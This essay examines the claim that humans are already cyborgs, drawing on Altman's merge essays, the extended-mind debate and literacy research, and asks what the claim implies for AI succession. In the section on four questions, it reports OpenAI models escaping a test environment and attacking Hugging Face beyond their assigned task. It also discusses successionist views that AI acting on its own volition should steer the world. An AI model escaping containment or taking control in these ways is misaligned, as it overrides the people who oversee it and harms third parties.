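# The claim that humans are already cyborgs and what it implies for AI succession

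## What the claim says and how it is used to argue about AI

The claim that humans are already cyborgs holds that people and their machines are now so closely joined that there is no useful way to separate them. A cyborg, in the broad sense, is a living being whose normal functioning includes artificial parts. People who make the claim usually point to ordinary tools such as writing, phones and search engines. In the past decade, people have also used the claim to argue about artificial intelligence. Some argue that if humans have been merging with their tools all along, advanced AI may be one more stage of the merger, and the fear that it will replace humanity may be mistaken. Others start from the same claim but conclude that the merger must go further, because humans who stay apart from the machines will lose out to them. The philosophers, engineers and heads of companies in this debate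 often mean quite different things by "merged".

### Altman's version

A well-known example is *The Merge*, a short 2017 essay by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. People in Silicon Valley liked to guess at the time in which year humans and machines would merge, and most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. Altman argued that the merge had already begun a few years earlier and that people had missed it because it was gradual. As evidence, he wrote that phones tell us what to do and when, social media feeds determine how we feel, and search engines decide what we think. He added that the algorithms behind them pursue the goals their creators set, by means that no single person understands any longer, and that he found them very hard to resist. Every example is a case of a machine steering a person, which is odd given that Altman goes on to recommend merging.

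The rest of the essay goes quickly. AI changes people, people improve the AI, and the AI in turn helps with the design of better chips. Altman calls this co-evolution and thinks that probably nothing can stop it. Unless humanity destroys itself first, superhuman AI will come, and so will genetic enhancement and direct links between brains and machines. There would then be two species that both want to be the dominant one, on this planet and beyond it, and since only one can have that position they would come into conflict. A merge is therefore "probably our best-case scenario", because it would put everyone on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. The alternative is that humans serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade out. (A bootloader is the small program that runs when a computer is switched on; it loads the main system and has nothing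 more to do.)

Altman left the form of the merge open. It might mean electrodes in the brain, or everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot. Electrodes would make a machine part of a person's body, whereas a person who befriends a chatbot remains separate from it.

Altman returned to the idea in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that "the merge happens slowly", along a curve that appears vertical looking forward and flat looking back. The singularity is the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Altman expected some people to choose to "plug in" once there are fast brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals between a brain and a computer, and many others to go on living much as before. In 2017 he had cited social media feeds as proof that the merge was under way, but in this essay he used them as an example of misaligned AI because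 they exploit people's short-term impulses against their long-term preferences.

On 1 May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, contrasted that post with the 2017 essay and with Altman's 2016 remark to *The New Yorker* that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud. Torres argued that an uploaded mind would differ so much from a biological human that we would class it as a new species, so the extreme form of merging would itself be a replacement. The post and the remark are perhaps less at odds than Torres suggests, because the post may have denied only that AI would replace workers, which leaves open whether it would replace the species. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*, Altman went on to call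 "jobs doomerism" likely wrong in the long term, because people will find new and more fulfilling work.

In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in a company plan, *Built for broad benefit*, that AI should help people pursue their goals and "not become untethered from them", and that deciding what is worth doing will be a lasting role for humans. Under the same plan, OpenAI is to build an automated AI researcher, and AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. In an August interview reported in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in* (2026), Altman said that people should "deeply control the future" but also that society and the model will evolve together, which is close to the co-evolution of 2017. He has not given up on the literal kind of merge either. In January, OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026)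 announced that the company was investing in a brain-computer interface laboratory that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity.

### Where the word comes from

The term "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", comes from a proposal about space travel. In *Cyborgs and Space*, Clynes and Kline (1960) compared sending people into space in sealed cabins full of air to a fish trying to live on land by carrying a little water with it. They wanted to alter the body to suit the environment instead. Their cyborg was a person with added devices that extend the body's unconscious self-regulation, which already controls temperature and blood pressure. One design used a small pump capsule under the skin. A sensor would read the astronaut's blood pressure, and the system would compare the reading with a value suited to space and release a drug according to the difference. The capsule already existed,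 and the article included a photograph of a rat with one implanted. Clynes and Kline wanted the system to be automatic so that the astronaut would be free to explore and think, instead of being "a slave to the machine" who had to keep checking equipment to stay alive.

*A Cyborg Manifesto* (Haraway, 1991), which the feminist theorist Donna Haraway first published in 1985, extended the word "cyborg" to everybody. She argued that by the late twentieth century all people, even those without implants, were already hybrids of organism and machine, and that the border between the two was no longer firm. She described the essay as an attempt at an "ironic political myth", so her cyborg was a way of thinking about politics rather than a physiological finding. Many later users of the word also apply it to everybody, but without her irony.

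### Succession and successionism

The cyborg claim matters to arguments about AI because it might have implications for AI succession, in which AI replaces humanity as the main holder of power and maker of decisions. Humans might die out or live on, even comfortably. Successionism is the view that such an outcome would be acceptable or good. The Vox podcast The Gray Area describes it as a growing movement that sees AI as humanity's "rightful successor", which adds the claim that AI is entitled to take over.

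*Alignment and succession: the ideology of successionism*, a critical 2026 post on the blog No Set Gauge, credits the name "successionism" to the AI researcher Andrew Critch and distinguishes two forms of the view. Control successionism holds that human judgement should not direct the future. In its mildest version, this means only that societies might one day govern themselves through AI systems more trustworthy than present bureaucracies, which the post accepts as reasonable. In the version it attacks, AI systems acting on their own volition would steer the world and even individual lives. Experiential successionism is about whose experiences give the world its value. It holds that a universe with no humans or other organic life, only AIs, could have moral worth and might be better than ours. A person can hold either form without the other, for example by wanting AI rulers for the sake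 of human welfare.

Jan Kulveit, who works on the risks of AI, has complained that defenders of succession switch between a modest claim and a bold one. The modest claim is that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. The bold claim, as stated in *The memetics of AI successionism* (Kulveit, 2025), is that the forms likely to arrive if nobody prevents them are good. One reader answered Kulveit as a "unionist", a person who hopes for a balanced union of humans and AI. This reader did not want humanity replaced, and believed that AI succession could still preserve it. The cyborg claim is relevant to successionism here because someone who thinks that humans and AI are becoming one thing can see a shift of power towards AI as a change within that thing rather than a handover.

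### The continuity argument and its two uses

Advocates seldom state in full their argument from past mergers to future AI. We can call it the continuity argument, and it goes roughly as follows.

1. Humans have always relied on things outside their bodies to remember, calculate, communicate and decide.
2. In relying on these things humans have merged with them, so that humans are already cyborgs.
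3. Advanced AI is a further step of the same kind.
4. Steps of this kind change humanity without replacing it, as the earlier ones show.
5. Therefore advanced AI will change humanity without replacing it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. People disagree about what "merged" means in the second and what counts as "the same kind" in the third. If either term changes meaning from one line to the next, the conclusion does not follow.

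People use the argument in two ways. One is to reassure others that AI is only more of us, so there is no rival to fear. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's April 2026 statement, Altman (2026) offers a mild form of this reassurance. He compares AI to steam engines and electricity and writes that AI, "like others before", will give people more capability and agency. The passage does not mention merging and relies only on the third premise, that AI belongs in a familiar series of technologies.

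The claim is also used to advise people to merge further with machines so that AI doesn't replace them. Altman gives this advice in *The Merge*, and Elon Musk has given a similar version based on how fast a brain can exchange information with a computer. Someone who gives this advice cannot accept the whole continuity argument. If AI were bound to be only more of us, nobody would need to hurry, and Altman would have no reason to warn of a conflict between two species. The advice uses only the first two premises, which make closer union with machines seem like a continuation of what people do every day with their phones. The threat of a rival then gives them a reason to go further. Estep's 2026 version instead uses the idea of an existing merger to argue that AI may succeed us.

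### Three things "already merged" can mean

The weakest reading of "we have already merged with machines" is the dependence reading, on which we rely on machines and would be badly off without them. The part reading is stronger, and means that some machines are literally parts of our minds. Philosophers call a general form of this idea the extended mind thesis, which is the view that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind. The individual reading is stronger still, and means that humans and machines now form one evolving individual, roughly as the cells of an animal do.

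The dependence reading can be true when the other two are false. Altman and Pachocki open their plan with electricity reaching a rural American town in the 1920s. Before then, people hauled water, washed clothes by hand and kept food on ice. Afterwards, electric pumps and refrigerators did much of that work. Suppose a family in such a town has had power for thirty years. The hand pump has rusted, the ice seller has gone out of business, and a week without power would cause serious trouble. The dependence reading is plainly true of this family. But the power station isn't part of anyone's mind, because it stores none of the family's memories and does none of their reasoning. The family and the power company also aren't one evolving individual. The children inherit their parents' genes and perhaps the house, while the company builds and retires its equipment on its own schedule, and either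 could come to an end while the other continued.

Heavy dependence, then, does not by itself establish either of the stronger readings, and co-evolution does not establish the individual reading. Flowers and bees have shaped each other over a very long time and are still separate organisms. The evidence in *The Merge*, about phones that direct people and feeds that sway them, most directly shows influence and dependence. A conclusion like "AI is only more of us" requires either that machines are parts of people or that people and machines together make up a single individual.

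### Four questions

Tools differ in ways that the word "merged" hides, and four questions bring the differences out.

- Dependence: what does the person lose if someone removes the system?
- Goals: whose purposes does it serve?
- Checking: can the person catch and correct its errors?
- Independence: could it carry on without the person?

The question about goals has to allow for systems with goals of their own, meaning outcomes a system steers towards even when its user did not ask for them or would object. The phrase does not imply that the system is conscious.

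People already argue about AI in these terms, whether or not they care about cyborgs. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman said that the singularity had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Brian Jackson, an analyst at the Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed. Jackson said the singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. He thought the models met neither condition, because they were still working on a task that people had given them and OpenAI could shut them down. His answer on independence is clear enough, but his answer on goals is more debatable under the definition above, since the assigned task did not include attacking another company.

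The capsule that Clynes and Kline wanted to put under an astronaut's skin shows how the answers can look for a cyborg in the original sense. Dependence is as high as it can be, because the astronaut might die without the capsule. The astronaut can check almost nothing it does, by design, because it has to work "without the benefit of consciousness". Clynes and Kline saw that somebody would first have to know the right blood pressure for conditions in space; if the designers chose the wrong value, the device would keep the astronaut's blood pressure there. The capsule has no independence, since it regulates nothing without a body around it. Its goal is the astronaut's own survival, with one exception that Clynes and Kline discussed. An astronaut in a psychotic episode might deny being ill and refuse medication, so they wanted a crewmate, or someone on Earth, to be able to trigger the injection.

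## A notebook as part of a mind

The capsule that Clynes and Kline designed would have been part of an astronaut's body and regulated blood pressure, but it would not have done any thinking. To support the claim that our machines are already parts of our minds, we need a different example, in which something outside the body does what we would normally call thinking or remembering. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers supplied the standard one in *The extended mind* (1998), where they argued that a notebook can hold some of a person's beliefs. They noted that they had listed their names in order of how strongly they believed this, so Clark was the more convinced.

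### Inga, Otto and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which shapes fall down the screen and the player turns them to fit the gaps below. A player can imagine the shape turned or press a button to turn it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 100 on the screen, plus about 200 to select the button. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to line it up. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. They argued that if the implant's work is thinking, the button's is too, because the computation is the same. Replying that the button is outside the skull would assume the point in dispute.

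The comparison rests on what Clark calls the parity principle in *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the argument. According to this principle, when we work on a task, a part of the world is part of our thinking for as long as it carries out a process that we would readily call part of our thinking if it happened in the head.

Clark and Chalmers then turned to memory, because a sceptic could accept this about button-pressing and still hold that beliefs are in the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga surely believed that the museum was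 on 53rd Street before she thought about it, since most of a person's beliefs are out of mind at any given moment. (Philosophers call these dispositional beliefs.) Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what the stored memory does for her.

Otto uses his notebook as unthinkingly as Inga uses her memory, so their beliefs can be described in the same way. The usual objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about 53rd Street when he read it. But we could also say that Inga believed only that her memory held the address, and formed a new belief when she consulted it. Nobody describes Inga this way, because she doesn't think about her memory when she uses it. The comparison depends on Otto being well practised with his notebook. A man who bought his first notebook yesterday,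 and has to remind himself that it exists, would fit the two-step description rather well.

Clark and Chalmers also imagined a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks to 51st Street. If beliefs explain where people walk, the two men have different beliefs, and the difference is in what they wrote in their notebooks.

### Which notebooks qualify

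Most notebooks would fail Clark and Chalmers's test, which draws on four features of Otto's case. The first is that the notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it contains something relevant. A tourist who looks up one address in a guidebook doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a diary owner who often answers "I don't know" without opening the diary. The second feature is that Otto can get at the information directly and easily. If a person could recover a fact only after a long struggle, or with a psychotherapist's help, Clark and Chalmers would hesitate to call it a belief even if it were stored in the brain.

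Third, Otto automatically endorses what he reads. This excludes most of what other people tell us, because we usually weigh it first, though Clark and Chalmers allow for exceptions such as an unusually interdependent couple. Clark later used the same condition to exclude mobile access to Google. Finally, Otto consciously endorsed the information in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did. That would exclude an entry that a stranger slipped in, or a page he has not yet read.

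The condition about past endorsement has caused the most trouble. Clark and Chalmers called it arguable, since people may acquire ordinary beliefs through subliminal perception without ever endorsing them, and Clark left it off the shorter list in *Memento's Revenge*. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), the philosopher Robert Rupert pointed out that nearly every adult has a telephone, can easily reach directory assistance and accepts whatever number the operator gives. Without the endorsement condition, the first three conditions lead to the absurd conclusion that nearly every adult already has a belief about what each stranger's number in the directory is.

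Restoring the condition of conscious endorsement removes the absurdity, but it also weakens the case that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Endorsement happens inside the organism, so the organism now decides what gets into the mind, and it becomes natural to say that Otto uses the notebook while his mind stays inside his body. Rupert admits that defenders can accept the organism's deciding role, because their thesis requires only that some parts of a mind lie outside the body. They have good reason to keep the condition, because it separates notes that a person wrote from answers that nobody has considered yet. That distinction will matter for generative AI, the subject of a 2025 paper by Clark.

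### From one patient to human nature

Clark went on to argue that the rest of us resemble Otto more than we think, despite Otto's illness and unusual need. In *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (2000), he wrote that he was slowly becoming a cyborg, even though he had no implants and did not even wear glasses. The essay led to a book, *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003). First Things' *Natural-Born Cyborgs* quotes a passage from the book in which Clark says that the "biological skinbag" has not confined the human mind since people first spoke meaningful words.

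Clark argues that brains are good at completing patterns, as when someone hears the first bars of a song and recalls the rest, but much worse at long chains of logical steps. He sums this up as "Good at Frisbee, Bad at Logic". Yet people plan holidays, run economies and multiply 667 by 999. They do the multiplication on paper, first multiplying 9 by 7 and noting the result, then 9 by 6, and so on. Writing turns one hard problem into a series of easy ones that a pattern-completing brain can handle. Clark therefore considers the pen and paper part of the system that solves the problem.

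Clark bases his claim about human nature on how brains grow. Human brains are unusually plastic and human childhood is long. He drew on the neuroscientists Steven Quartz and Terry Sejnowski, who argued that learning builds new circuits in the cortex as well as adjusting old ones. A child's brain therefore develops around whatever words, symbols and instruments are there, and comes to rely on them. On this view, tools help form human nature instead of being added to a fixed one. Clark grants that some biological difference must have let humans, unlike other animals, start building such surroundings, but he suspects it was small.

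All this is good support for the dependence reading of "already merged", but weaker support for the part reading. The dependence is deeper than that of a town that has come to need electricity, because the tools shape the brain itself. But legs evolved to push against the ground, and they develop badly in a child who never stands, yet the ground is not part of the legs. Clark still needs the argument about Otto to show that the tools brains recruit are parts of minds.

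### Being coupled to a mind and being part of one

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the argument about Otto rests on a mistake, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* opens with a joke about it, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to the mathematician. Two things are coupled when they interact closely, and the fallacy is to infer from this that one is part of the other. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract, for example, are coupled to the muscle without being part of it.

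They say that whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind depends on its own nature, so we need an account of what makes any process cognitive. On their account, cognition runs on particular kinds of causal process, which as far as we know occur only in brains, and it involves content that does not derive from convention. The written word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way, whereas a thought about a dog, on this account, gets its meaning some other way. Otto's notebook contains only conventional marks.

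Clark answers Adams and Aizawa's joke with a parallel one. Why did a neuron in the monkey's visual cortex think that there was a spiral? Because it was coupled to the monkey. This is just as silly, yet the neuron is part of the monkey's mind, so a part need not be able to do what the whole does. Clark and Chalmers never said that the notebook thinks, and their conditions were an attempt to say which couplings make a thing part of a thinking system. To answer the objection about conventional marks, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen, which they can read later. The stored pictures would be as conventional as Otto's handwriting, but we would still count them as Martian memory. Anyone who agrees, but denies that Otto's notebook is part of his memory, has to find some other difference between the two.

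Clark accepts that coupling alone is not enough. In his 2008 book *Supersizing the mind*, he notes that rain on his window in Edinburgh might happen to pace his thoughts, but it is only a backdrop because it does not belong to any system that exists to help him think. He contrasts this with cases in which a person produces something that feeds back into their own thinking, as a turbocharger uses an engine's exhaust to drive more air into the engine. His main example is gesture. Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues had children memorise a list, solve mathematical problems and then recall the list. Children who had been told to keep their hands still during the mathematics remembered less. Memory suffered equally when people simply happened not to gesture, so the effort of keeping still was not the cause.

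The experiment is good evidence that moving the hands lightens the load on the brain. It doesn't settle whether the movement is itself part of thinking, and someone who agrees with Adams and Aizawa can accept every result and still deny that it is. Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher take a middle position in *Cognitive Spread*. They deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, but they want a stricter condition, that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its symbols mean.

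Clark and his critics disagree partly about how much he was claiming. In his reply, he says that he and Chalmers argued only that minds would extend into the world in easily imagined circumstances, leaving open how often they do. Adams and Aizawa answered, in *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, that this possibility is not radical, since many philosophers who define mental states by their function already accept it. They have a point, and it counts against the slogan more than against the 1998 article. "Humans are already cyborgs" is a claim about actual people and tools, so on the part reading it requires such extension to be common, which is a stronger thesis.

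### Support without parthood

Rupert offers a rival account of the same facts, the embedded view, which holds that thinking depends on outside props far more than psychologists used to suppose, but that the props remain outside the mind. He imagines a man who wants to speak to a friend across a room. If the friend is the only other living thing there, the man needs only a quick look for signs of life, not a detailed picture of the room in his head. The room makes his task easier without becoming part of his mind. Rupert argues that if the embedded view explains as much as Clark's, we should prefer it because it disturbs less of what we already believe. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, who thinks the extended view can be defended, agrees that its supporters carry the burden of proof.

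Rupert also compared notebooks with what psychologists know about memory. In one kind of experiment, people learn pairs of names, say John and his wife Sally. The experimenter then tells them that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and that John's wife is now Mary. People learn the second list more slowly than the first because the old pairs get in the way. Someone with a notebook would just write down the second list. In another experiment, people who had to remember the pair "cow" and "ball" did better if they made up their own sentence linking the words than if they read the experimenters' sentence. Making up the entries in a notebook would hardly make them easier to find. Rupert didn't run the notebook versions, but it is hard to believe the results would be different. He concluded that memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing, and that a science of memory gains little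 by lumping them together.

Clark does not dispute the differences. In *Memento's Revenge* he says that he and Chalmers have in mind a coarse role, in which the person typically trusts the information and it guides choice, reasoning and action in roughly the usual ways. A stricter test would disqualify an alien whose recall was slightly faster than ours. He also suspects that the brain's own mechanisms differ from one another as much as any of them differs from a notebook. In *Supersizing the mind* he cites work by Wayne Gray and colleagues as evidence that scientists can study brain and tool together. They argue that people either look up a fact or recall it, depending on which is quicker, even if the difference is only milliseconds.

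That result fits both views. A brain may process a fact the same way whether it comes from memory or a screen, and the screen may still be only a source. Clark himself says both sides should admit that there are other ways of dividing up the same facts. If so, whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind may be partly a choice between descriptions, which is weak support for any conclusion about who should run the world.

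Kim Sterelny's objection has more practical weight. According to Clark, Sterelny observed that notebooks are kept in a shared space, where other agents can tamper with them. The parts of a body have evolved to cooperate, so the signals between them need little vetting, but perception has to cope with creatures that hide, bluff and lie. Clark replied that the notebook's status depends on how far its user actually stays on guard. If Otto noticed that somebody was altering his entries and began to double-check them, the notebook would then stop being part of his mind.

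On this view, a tool is part of the mind only while its user mostly relies on it without checking it. Under Clark's shorter list of conditions, even a forged entry would count as Otto's belief as long as he suspected nothing. So even if something has become part of a person's mind, that is no evidence that it is accurate or serves the person's interests.

Sterelny prefers to treat extended minds as a special case of niche construction, in which living things change their surroundings and so the conditions of their own lives. He traces human reliance on cognitive tools to very plastic brains, surroundings rich in things to learn from, and families that support learners well into adolescence. Much of this agrees with *Natural-Born Cyborgs*, but Sterelny describes a scaffold around the mind where Clark sees an addition to it. Otto's notebook is an extreme kind of scaffold because it is reliable,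 fitted to one owner and used by nobody else. Languages and schools do far more for human thought, and they are not part of any one person's mind.

Richard Menary and John Sutton argue that minds extend, but they do not base the argument on parity. (Most of the papers in this dispute appear together in *The Extended Mind* (Menary, 2010).) In a passage that P2P Foundation's *Extended Mind Hypothesis* reproduces, Sutton calls many of our mental states hybrids, spread unevenly over biological and non-biological things. On this version, a notebook matters because it is unlike a brain: what is written in it stays the same, while memories blend and shift. Rupert's experiments then only describe what the notebook is good for. Clark had similarly written in 2000 that tools typically complement the brain rather than replicate it. But parity, whatever its faults, gave people a way to decide what counts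 as part of a mind. Dictionaries, road maps and calendars all complement the brain, so without parity we need some other reason to call one of them part of a mind and another merely useful.

### The organism at the centre

Clark noticed that the work of Gray and colleagues raised a puzzle for his view. If it is the brain that treats inner and outer sources of information impartially, the brain seems to have a special place after all. In *Supersizing the mind*, he answered by separating two processes. The brain leads in recruiting the notes, gestures and instruments that a task requires, but once they are in place, the thinking runs through all of them. He compared this to a spider, whose body spins and maintains the web that helps it to live. He concluded that human cognition is "organism centered even if it is not organism bound", and thought this held in most real cases and perhaps all.

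Clark did not mean that the brain contains a central controller. Another critic, Keith Butler, had argued that notebooks cannot be part of the mind because the brain always has the final say. Clark responded by applying the same test inside the head. If only the frontal lobes had the final say, the mind would shrink to the frontal lobes, and a person's stored memories would no longer be part of it.

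The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins thinks Clark still gives the brain too much credit. In *Enculturating the Supersized Mind*, he finds Clark ambivalent about who or what assembles these extended systems, and stresses that a culture also shapes the people who grow up in it. Otto, for example, invented neither writing nor street numbers. But a culture is made up of people and what they do, so Hutchins's point implies that the centre of these systems is spread across many people, not that it lies in their tools.

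Anyone who uses the thesis to support AI succession runs into this limit. Otto's notebook is part of him because of what it does in his thinking. If an AI system decided what to do, and people supplied it with data or were no longer there, Clark and Chalmers's argument would not make that system part of a human mind. Clark's "perhaps" leaves room for a future arrangement with a different centre, but calling that arrangement human would require a separate argument.

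Clark holds that thought depends on function rather than on any special ingredient in brain tissue. This helps the successionist in one respect, since it means a machine could in principle have a mind. But that mind would be the machine's own. A successionist who argues that AI may take our place because it can think too therefore gives up the reassurance that AI cannot take our place because it is us.

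Clark and Chalmers also suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Taking Otto's notebook would then be more like injuring him than stealing from him. If our tools really are parts of us, we have reason to care a great deal about who else can alter them.

### The four questions for Otto's notebook

Suppose Otto leaves the notebook on a bus. He loses the address of the museum and nearly everything else he has learned since he fell ill, and he may be unable to get through the day without help. Clark would say he has lost some of his beliefs, and Rupert would say he has lost a tool for looking things up, but he is severely dependent on the notebook on either account.

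The notebook serves Otto's purposes and has none of its own. Otto wanted to go to the museum before he looked up its address, so the notebook didn't steer him there. Another person could steer him by writing in it, but the purposes would then be that person's.

Otto has trouble checking his notebook, even though he can read every entry and no entry changes unless somebody changes it. He trusts the notebook by habit, as he must if it is to count as part of his mind, and he often has no memory to compare it with. He mostly discovers errors by acting on them, as his twin will when he walks up and down 51st Street, fails to find the museum, asks someone and crosses out the entry.

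The notebook has almost no independence. If it were left on the bus, the address would still be on the page, and another passenger could read it. But the notebook can't add an entry or go to the museum, and it does nothing until somebody opens it.

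## Writing as the oldest example of merging with a tool

Otto and his notebook are imaginary, and his illness makes him an unusual user. Writing in general supports the continuity argument much better. People have used it for thousands of years, it appears to have changed how they think, and nobody thinks it replaced them. Researchers can also test its effects by comparing the many adults who never learned to read with those who did.

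### What Socrates objected to

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents letters and offers them to King Thamus as an elixir of memory and wisdom. (The Greek word for the elixir, *pharmakon*, can mean a medicine or a poison.) Thamus replies that inventors are poor judges of their own inventions. He says that people who trust writing will stop practising their memory and become forgetful, and that they will read a great deal without a teacher and seem wise when they are not. They will rely on "external characters which are no part of themselves". Thamus is therefore an early opponent of the view that a tool like writing can become part of the person who uses it.

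Socrates then adds his own complaint that written words, like figures in a painting, look alive but can't answer questions. They reach people who understand the subject and people who don't, and the writer isn't there to defend them against a bad reader. Socrates accepts writing as a pastime and as a store of reminders for old age, but he thinks serious teaching needs a speaker who can respond.

Laboratory evidence goes against the prediction that writing would weaken memory. Eviatar and Huettig (2021), in *The literate mind*, list better verbal memory among the measured effects of literacy. Reciting Homer is a different task from a laboratory test, though, and Thamus may have been right that people who write things down get less practice at such feats. But some communities use writing to train memory. Scribner and Cole (1978), in *Unpackaging literacy*, describe Qur'anic schools among the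 Vai of north-western Liberia. Boys met around a fire twice a day and memorised verses from boards they held, at first without being able to read the letters or understand the Arabic. Most never learned the language. Their training hardly supports Thamus's fear that writing causes forgetfulness, but it does resemble his other worry, that people would read without understanding.

Socrates complained that a page cannot answer questions, and he was right. Readers have made up for this by writing commentaries, arguing with one another and going to school.

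### The thesis that literacy changed thought

In the twentieth century several scholars argued nearly the opposite of Thamus, that writing had made new kinds of thinking possible. The best-known statement is *The Consequences of Literacy* (1963), in which the anthropologist Jack Goody and the literary scholar Ian Watt argued that the alphabet had played a dramatic part in Greek civilisation. As the psychologist David Olson summarises their argument, it sharpened the distinction between myth and history and encouraged kinds of thought that draw on formal logic. In a later passage, included in New Learning Online's *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, Goody stressed that writing lets people scrutinise what someone has said in a new way. A reader can lay two statements side by side and notice that they conflict, which is much harder with two speeches heard a month apart.

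Walter Ong's version is the most useful for arguing from writing to AI. In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), Ong observed that Plato thought of writing as an alien technology, much as many people now think of the computer. We find it hard to see writing that way because we have made it "so much a part of ourselves", even though it requires pens, inks and carefully prepared surfaces. If he is right, a device that seems foreign to one generation can seem like part of human nature to a later one. Ong also saw that literate people are biased judges of this, and *Writing Is a Technology That Restructures Thought* (1986) opens with the warning that literacy tends to become the standard for all human expression and thought.

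The evidence for the thesis was mostly historical, and Scribner and Cole objected that we can't infer from a change in a culture what happens in one person's head. New ways of reasoning may have started in written texts and later spread by talk, for instance between teacher and pupil, in which case a person could pick them up without writing. Psychologists had compared individuals, but usually children who went to school with children who didn't. Patricia Greenfield found that schooled Wolof children in Senegal sorted pictures more flexibly than unschooled ones and explained their sorting better, and she connected this with written language, though children do many things at school besides learning to read.

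### Literacy without schooling among the Vai

Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole chose to study the Vai because they could separate literacy from schooling there. The Vai had invented their own script about 150 years earlier, with around 200 characters that stand for syllables. In practice only men learned it, from a friend or relative, over two weeks to two months. Scribner and Cole (1978) report in *Literacy without Schooling* that 20 to 25 per cent of Vai men could read the script, and that their material lives were much like those of men who could not. Smaller groups read Arabic, or English, which they had learned at school.

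The researchers gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those Greenfield and Olson had used. People with more schooling did better. On these measures, people who could read only the Vai script did no better than people who could not read at all.

Scribner and Cole then tested a narrower idea, that reading makes people more aware of language itself. They asked people to define words, reason through syllogisms, distinguish an object from its name and explain what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Vai readers had a small advantage on some tasks, especially the grammar task. But a good score on one task hardly predicted a good score on another, so there was no sign of a general awareness of language behind them.

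The researchers then changed their method, watching what people did with the script and designing tests to match. The Vai mostly wrote letters, which went from town to town by taxi, and writers were expected to begin by telling the reader what sort of message was coming. The researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, once face to face and once in a dictated letter. Vai readers gave far more of the necessary information both times, and nearly always started by saying what kind of game it was.

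*Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a history by the researchers' laboratory, LCHC, recounts that the readers were also good at picture puzzles. One puzzle showed a chicken (*ti-ye*) and a paddle (*laa*), and the answer was the word for "waterside", which sounds like the two words put together. People who could not read solved such puzzles about half the time.

So the Vai script improved skills close to those people practised when using it. Even on the tests where readers did best, some non-readers scored just as well. This is strong evidence that a script alone doesn't teach people logic, but weaker evidence against Goody and Watt, because the Vai used writing for letters, lists and private notebooks, and the researchers rarely found essays that argued a case. Scribner and Cole allowed that wider effects might appear where people use writing for many purposes.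 But if so, the people who argued in writing and taught others to do it deserve much of the credit for Greek logic.

Some newer studies report broader benefits. *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function* reports that among older adults in India who averaged less than a year of schooling, those who were illiterate did worse in every kind of thinking tested. One explanation it offers is that people who can't read have fewer chances to do stimulating work. That might explain why the results differ from those in Liberia, where no traditional Vai occupation required reading.

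Gedik, De la Garza and Dabrowska (2026), in *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task*, told stories to 41 illiterate and 35 literate Turkish women and asked what one character believed about another's beliefs. The literate women scored 81 per cent and the illiterate women about 20, and reading speed accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in scores. But the literate women had also spent an average of 17 years in education. To score, the women also had to answer control questions, such as where a bar of chocolate was now, and the illiterate women got these right less than half the time. On the question about beliefs alone, the literate women scored 84 per cent and the illiterate women 51. The test may partly have measured how used the women were to being tested.

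Current defenders of the literacy thesis claim less than Goody and Watt did. *The Enhanced Literate Mind Hypothesis* proposes that reading strengthens a range of language and thinking skills, but that literate and illiterate people share the same basic command of everyday spoken language.

### What reading does to the brain

Brain scans provide the best evidence that writing becomes part of people in some physical sense. *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) reports scans of 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults. Ten could not read, 22 had not gone to school but had learned to read as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The group who learned as adults let the researchers separate the effects of reading from those of schooling, as Scribner and Cole had done with the Vai.

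In better readers, a small area of the left visual cortex responded more strongly to written words. Written sentences also activated nearly all of the left-hemisphere network that handles speech, but not in people who couldn't read. In a region that processes the sounds of speech, even the response to spoken sentences was about twice as strong in literate people as in illiterate people. Nearly all of these effects were present in people who had learned to read as adults, though most of them read only moderately well.

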